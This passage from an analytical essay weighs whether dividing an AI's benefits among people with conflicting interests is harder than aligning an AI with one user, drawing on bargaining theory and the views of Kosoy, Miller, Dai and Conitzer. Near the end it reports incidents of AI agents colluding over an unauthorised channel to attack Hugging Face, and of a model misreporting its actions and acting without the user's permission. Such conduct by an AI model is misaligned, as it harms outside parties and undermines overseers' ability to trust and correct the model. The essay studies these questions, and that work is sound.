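Kosoy's other suggestions would make the AI less dependent on what people tell it. It could learn from how people behaved before they had any reason to influence it. This is like a costly demonstration, since people lived with the results of what they did. Kosoy wonders whether such data contain enough information. Ben's past behaviour may show that he prefers Y to Z, but it is much less likely to show whether Z is worth 0.2 or 0.12 to him, especially if nothing like these plans has existed before.

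A less powerful AI might instead serve as a perfect lie detector, but Kosoy is unsure whether it could detect self-deception. If Ben convinces himself that he can hardly stand Z, he is no longer lying when he says so, but he still gains from the false report.

People can also misreport their preferences even when they have no motive to lie. Wu asked people to choose between texts, then secretly swapped some of their choices, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from its data changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A lie detector would not flag most of these people, because they believe what they are saying.

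More speculatively, a weaker AI might help scan people's minds into computers, where a more powerful AI could inspect their preferences directly. Kosoy notes that this would also help align AI with a single user.

The AI could also start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. Suppose it has inferred from studying similar people that Z is worth between 0.15 and 0.25 to Ben. The lowest report it will accept is then 0.15, which gives him about 0.529 under Nash's rule, compared with 0.545 if the AI accepted 0.12. Narrowing the range would reduce his gain further. But if Z really were worth only 0.05 to him, the AI would reject his honest answer as a lie, so this protection would disadvantage the people with the most unusual values.

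## Is dividing harder than aligning?

Even if an AI knew exactly what Ann and Ben wanted, its developers would still have to choose a rule for dividing its efforts between them and make the AI follow it. Researchers disagree about whether choosing the rule or making the AI follow it is the bigger obstacle, and therefore about which to work on first.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has criticised alignment researchers for neglecting conflicts between people. Aligning an AI with a group is harder than aligning it with one person, but Miller and one of his readers disagreed about how hard it would be to extend a single-user solution to a group. The reader thought this would be much easier than aligning an AI with one person in the first place, so researchers should concentrate on the single-user problem. Miller suspected that the extension would be harder, and wasn't sure that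 solving the single-user problem would help much with it.

### Why dividing might be harder

Miller asks which humans an AI should be aligned with. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't please them all. An AI that advises an army platoon might learn its goals from the lieutenant and sergeants who use it. These leaders care about their careers and families as well as the mission, the soldiers under them have other priorities, and nearby civilians may have no say. Miller lists several people the AI could put first, including the buyer, the most frequent user, and whoever poses the biggest risk of a lawsuit. Engineers could try to build an AI that puts any of these people first, but no experiment would show which choice was right.

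With a single user, an AI can be right or wrong about what that user prefers. Suppose it assumes that plan Z is worth 0.5 to Ann, when the true value is 0.9. The AI will give up Z for a 60 per cent chance of X, which Ann would never do, so her choices reveal the mistake. But the choices Ann and Ben make for themselves could not reveal that equal weights were a mistake, or that the fallback should have been a coin toss. The impossibility theorems also show that no rule has every property people would like.

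Miller goes further, saying that game theory rules out a single agent representing a group whose members' interests conflict, except in a few special cases. This is true only if representing a group means giving all its members everything they want. Ann and Ben rank the plans in opposite orders, yet Nash's lottery gives each of them at least half of what they could hope for. Miller also thinks product recommendation systems already learn individual preferences quite well. But predicting which film Ann will watch is much easier than making a powerful AI act on her wishes in situations she has never imagined.

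People who expect a bad share may also prevent a shared AI from being built. Critch expects people to be more likely to abandon negotiations that are difficult or complicated, even if they aren't hopeless. He fears a race between countries and also imagines households whose robots work against each other. Once people have separate systems, the question of whose values a shared one should serve no longer matters. Since a race leaves less time for safety, a quarrel over shares can cause an alignment failure.

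Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries about what people would do with an AI that served them faithfully. He thinks many alignment researchers assume that people are unsure about morality and eager to reason about it, but that this is true of few people other than moral philosophers. He believes most people use moral beliefs to compete for status, and that such beliefs have often led them to commit atrocities. An obedient AI could help them punish their enemies on a vast scale. Part of Dai is more afraid of many futures in which researchers have solved alignment than of one in which an AI wipes out all life. If he is right, not every division is better than losing control, although he fears what people want as much as how an AI would divide things between them.

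### Why aligning might be harder

Kosoy thinks multi-user alignment is important but would solve the single-user problem first. One reason to agree with her is that a division has no effect until an AI follows it. If Ann and Ben agree on Nash's lottery but their AI pursues some other goal, both may end up with nothing.

Dividing also doesn't require a uniquely correct answer. Switching between Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes what Ann and Ben each get by only about 0.03, so using the wrong one would hurt them far less than an AI that serves neither of them. Even plan Z, a poor deal for Ben, gives him 0.2 instead of 0. But the example may make compromise look too easy, because it assumes that losing control is no worse for Ben than letting Ann have her way. Someone who thought a rival's victory was far worse than extinction would see less reason to compromise.

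Another of Miller's readers argued that much of alignment doesn't depend on the division. An aligned AI would be honest, accept correction and not try to seize power, and none of this requires deciding how much weight each person gets. Miller replied that people have to provide the feedback that trains such behaviour, and that choosing those people largely decides who will control what the AI is used for. His reply is stronger for accepting correction than for honesty. An AI can be honest with everyone, but if Ann and Ben want to correct it in opposite ways, it can't accept both corrections. A different reader answered Miller that many safety researchers fear that no method proposed so far will prevent powerful AI from causing many deaths. Someone with that fear wouldn't see conflicts between people as the source of almost all the hard problems.

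Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gives a reason to doubt that even one person's preferences define a clear target. He assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect, would obey us, and asks what we could sensibly tell it to do. Because it would have options we can't conceive of, he compares it to humans who serve ants. If the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, they farm anteaters and release them next to the ants' colonies. If they may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die. If they are supposed to do what the ants would want if they understood more, a council of humans has to guess how ants would feel about space travel. Conitzer isn't sure this question has an answer, because an ant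 that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

None of these problems comes from a conflict between ants. A superintelligence that served only Ann could face the same problems, so the contrast between having a clear target when serving one person and having none when serving two may weaken as AI becomes more powerful.

Kosoy and Dai disagree about how clear the target is even without a superintelligence. Kosoy thinks people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral argument mostly affects which values they claim to have. If so, an AI could discover Ann's values by finding the ones that make her behaviour look most rational. Dai doesn't know what his own values are and hopes to work them out by reasoning. If Ann is like him, her values will depend on how she reflects, and an AI could influence the result. Kosoy pointed out that this problem would also arise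 with a single user, and Dai thought that was reasonable.

### How much a larger share is worth

How much the division matters depends on how much people gain from having more. Suppose an AI creates 10¹⁰ (ten billion) times Ann's current resources, and her utility is the base-10 logarithm of her resources, so each tenfold increase is worth one unit. If she gets everything, she gains 10 units. If she gets 1 per cent, she has 10⁸ times her current resources and gains 8 units. But if her utility is proportional to her resources, a 1 per cent share gives her only 1 per cent of the possible gain.

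| Ann's share | Part of the possible gain she keeps, logarithmic utility | Part she keeps, proportional utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 97% | 50% |
| 1 per cent | 80% | 1% |
| One ten-billionth | 0% | 0% |

So abundance makes the division much less important to someone who mainly wants a good life for herself and her family. But the last row shows that the resources have to grow much faster than the number of people sharing them. If ten billion people divided them equally, each would have only what Ann has now.

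Growth also doesn't let more people have the highest status. When Dai asked Kosoy to describe her personal utopia, she included high status and an especially important role in events, to whatever extent not everyone can have them. And someone who wants to prevent suffering will care about what happens in the other 99 per cent, because more resources there could lead to more victims.

A utilitarian values resources almost in proportion to their amount, because twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives. Dai roughly guesses that a universe of private worlds would lie halfway between a lifeless universe and the best possible one on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a utilitarian would find it barely better than the lifeless one. For example, if the best possible universe contained 10²⁰ units of well-being, one with 10¹⁰ units would be halfway there on a logarithmic scale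 but would contain only a ten-billionth as much.

Kosoy replied that there may be no sincere utilitarians, and that she isn't troubled by disappointing an imaginary one. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but he thinks that something close to utilitarianism may be correct, and he doesn't want the future to be a huge disappointment by whatever values he finally settles on. Kosoy answered that if most people turn out to be utilitarians, a fair way of combining their values will produce a world that utilitarians like. That wouldn't help Dai if he became a utilitarian and most people didn't.

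### Racing for a larger share

The same figures show when a dispute over shares could lead to a race. Suppose Ann can either accept a share or race Ben for everything, with the loser keeping only their current resources. If Ann has an 80 per cent chance of winning and her utility is logarithmic, she can expect to gain 8 units from racing, so she will accept any share above 1 per cent. If her utility is proportional to her resources, she will accept only a share above 80 per cent. If Ben is equally sure he would win, they can easily reach a deal when their utility is logarithmic, but no deal is possible when it is proportional. Even with logarithmic utility, no deal is possible if both are more than about 97 per cent sure of winning.

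People with logarithmic utility still care how large their shares are. Moving from 1 per cent to half of everything raises Ann's gain from 8 to 9.7 units. To get the larger share, she would accept up to about a 17 per cent risk of gaining nothing. She would take less risk if failure meant death, but a group with a small share could still find it worthwhile to endanger an otherwise safe project.

Kosoy would solve single-user alignment first, but her position shows how people could still fight over a bad enough division. She thinks a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves so that it could use their atoms for happier minds. She would still choose it over an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, a common example of an AI with a goal that nobody wants. But if there were a half-decent chance of something better, she would actively oppose anyone who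 tried to build the utilitarian one, and she calls such a project "essentially enemy combatants".

She wants multi-user alignment to produce a settlement that meets five conditions:

1. It is acceptable to her personally.
2. It is acceptable to the vast majority of people, at least if they think it through rationally and argue honestly.
3. It is acceptable to key stakeholders.
4. It leaves as few Pareto improvements as possible unused.
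5. It stands out enough from the alternatives for people to coordinate on it.

She uses "acceptable" to mean much better than the paperclips, and good enough that nobody would think it worth starting a race or a war to get something better.

These conditions don't require finding the one correct set of weights, because many divisions could meet the first four. But what people will accept depends on how likely they think they are to win a race, so powerful and overconfident people can demand more. A settlement could meet all five conditions and still give nothing to a small minority with no power, unless others cared about them. Giving everyone the personal veto in Kosoy's first condition would also let spoilers block the settlement. The fifth condition may favour equal shares, which are easier to explain than Nash's product. But people who would do better under another rule will probably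 argue that their preferred rule is the obvious choice.

### Postponing the division

If researchers solve alignment first, somebody will control the aligned AI before people have agreed on their shares. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an even chance of building it, and whoever builds it will carry out their own favourite plan. If Ann builds it, Ben will have nothing to bargain with. But while neither knows who will build it, their fallback is the coin toss between X and Y, and Nash's rule gives each of them slightly more than half.

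Agreeing early is worth much more when there are resources to share. In the abundance example with logarithmic utility, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth 5 units and a guaranteed half is worth 9.7. So both people have a strong reason to agree on equal shares before they know who will win. Ben still needs assurance that Ann will keep her promise. An AI that reliably followed their agreement could provide that assurance, but they would first have to solve the alignment problem.

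Kosoy suggests that an early AI might help work out a better division for a later, more powerful one, but she also sees a danger that the small group controlling the early AI would impose its own preferences. Some safety proposals depend on concentrating power, so the openness that would reassure Ben could make the AI less safe. In one proposal, an AI imitates people who think about problems for a very long time. Kosoy explains that this reduces the danger from unsafe AI by giving a small group power over everyone else, including people who might launch one. More transparency could undo that protection. In another proposal, AIs debate each other before human judges. If the debates were more transparent, an AI could try to manipulate public opinion, which is easier than manipulating a few carefully chosen judges.

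Miller expects companies and governments to build AI for their own profit or power. A reader replied that, ideally, only one organisation would be allowed to build AI as capable as humans. Its members would have to pledge to act altruistically and pass a test of whether they keep promises, and most of the world's governments would enforce its monopoly. The reader admitted that existing governments would probably make this look dystopian. Governments would also have to agree on who runs the organisation, which is already a dispute over power.

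We could also ask an aligned AI to choose the division. Conitzer thinks that an AI less capable than a superintelligence might help us decide how to instruct one, but expects it to know about as little as we do about how the world looks to a superintelligence. A superintelligence might discover which division is right, but only if there are objective moral facts, and people might not like the answer. Conitzer suggests that instructing a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that we would have to solve every problem in philosophy to do it really well.

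He doesn't conclude that we should give up. Computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they don't expect to solve both perfectly and quickly, and people might make progress over a long period of reflection if they can avoid a race. But avoiding a race probably requires at least a temporary agreement about shares. That agreement could guarantee everyone a minimum, forbid irreversible uses of the AI, and leave the exact weights for later.

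Dai doubts that people would use the extra time to question their views. Someone who asks an aligned AI to make them more moral might partly want fewer doubts about what they already believe. If the AI obeyed, people could become more certain of their opinions before anyone had examined those opinions. Dai would rather build an AI that encourages people to reflect and helps them do it well. Its designers would then have to decide how far it should push users who don't want to reflect.

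### Whether AI systems follow even one developer

Recent incidents suggest that developers still can't reliably control AI systems that work only for them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model sometimes misreported its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

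Neither problem came from a disagreement over weights, and a perfect bargaining rule would not have prevented either. The two problems are good evidence that single-user alignment remains unsolved, but weaker evidence that it is the harder problem, because nobody has tried to divide the benefits of a powerful AI among people with opposed interests. OpenAI also found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. An obedient AI would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face, since it would have carried out the same attack if its developer had ordered it to.

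### What would change people's minds

Experiments can partly test how much difficulty extra users add. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, conflict between users more than doubled the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gives some support to Miller's view. But the experimenters had already told the models whose instructions came first, and training on examples with several users might remove much of the increase. If training removed the increase, carrying out an agreed division would look like a small extra step, though people would still have to agree on one.

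Kosoy's side should take division more seriously if outside investigators find that powerful AIs stay within their instructions even when nobody is watching and breaking the rules would help them succeed. The main remaining danger would then be the people who gave the instructions. The same applies if governments consider a joint project safe but reject it because they dislike their shares, which is how Critch expects a race to begin.

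Miller's side should become more optimistic about dividing if rival companies or countries let a bargaining rule govern a shared AI when the stakes were high, and the losers abided by the result. If AIs kept escaping control even when all their users wanted the same thing, that would be further evidence that aligning is harder. Dai might worry less if people tended to give up their most cruel moral beliefs after they had time to reflect and honest advice from an AI.

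Researchers could also test the abundance argument by asking people to choose between a guaranteed 1 per cent of an enormous fortune and a chance of all of it. Someone with logarithmic utility, as in the example, would want at least an 80 per cent chance, while someone whose utility was proportional to the money would accept any chance above 1 per cent. People may choose differently when the offer is real. The most useful answers would come from the leaders of governments and AI companies, because they could start a race.
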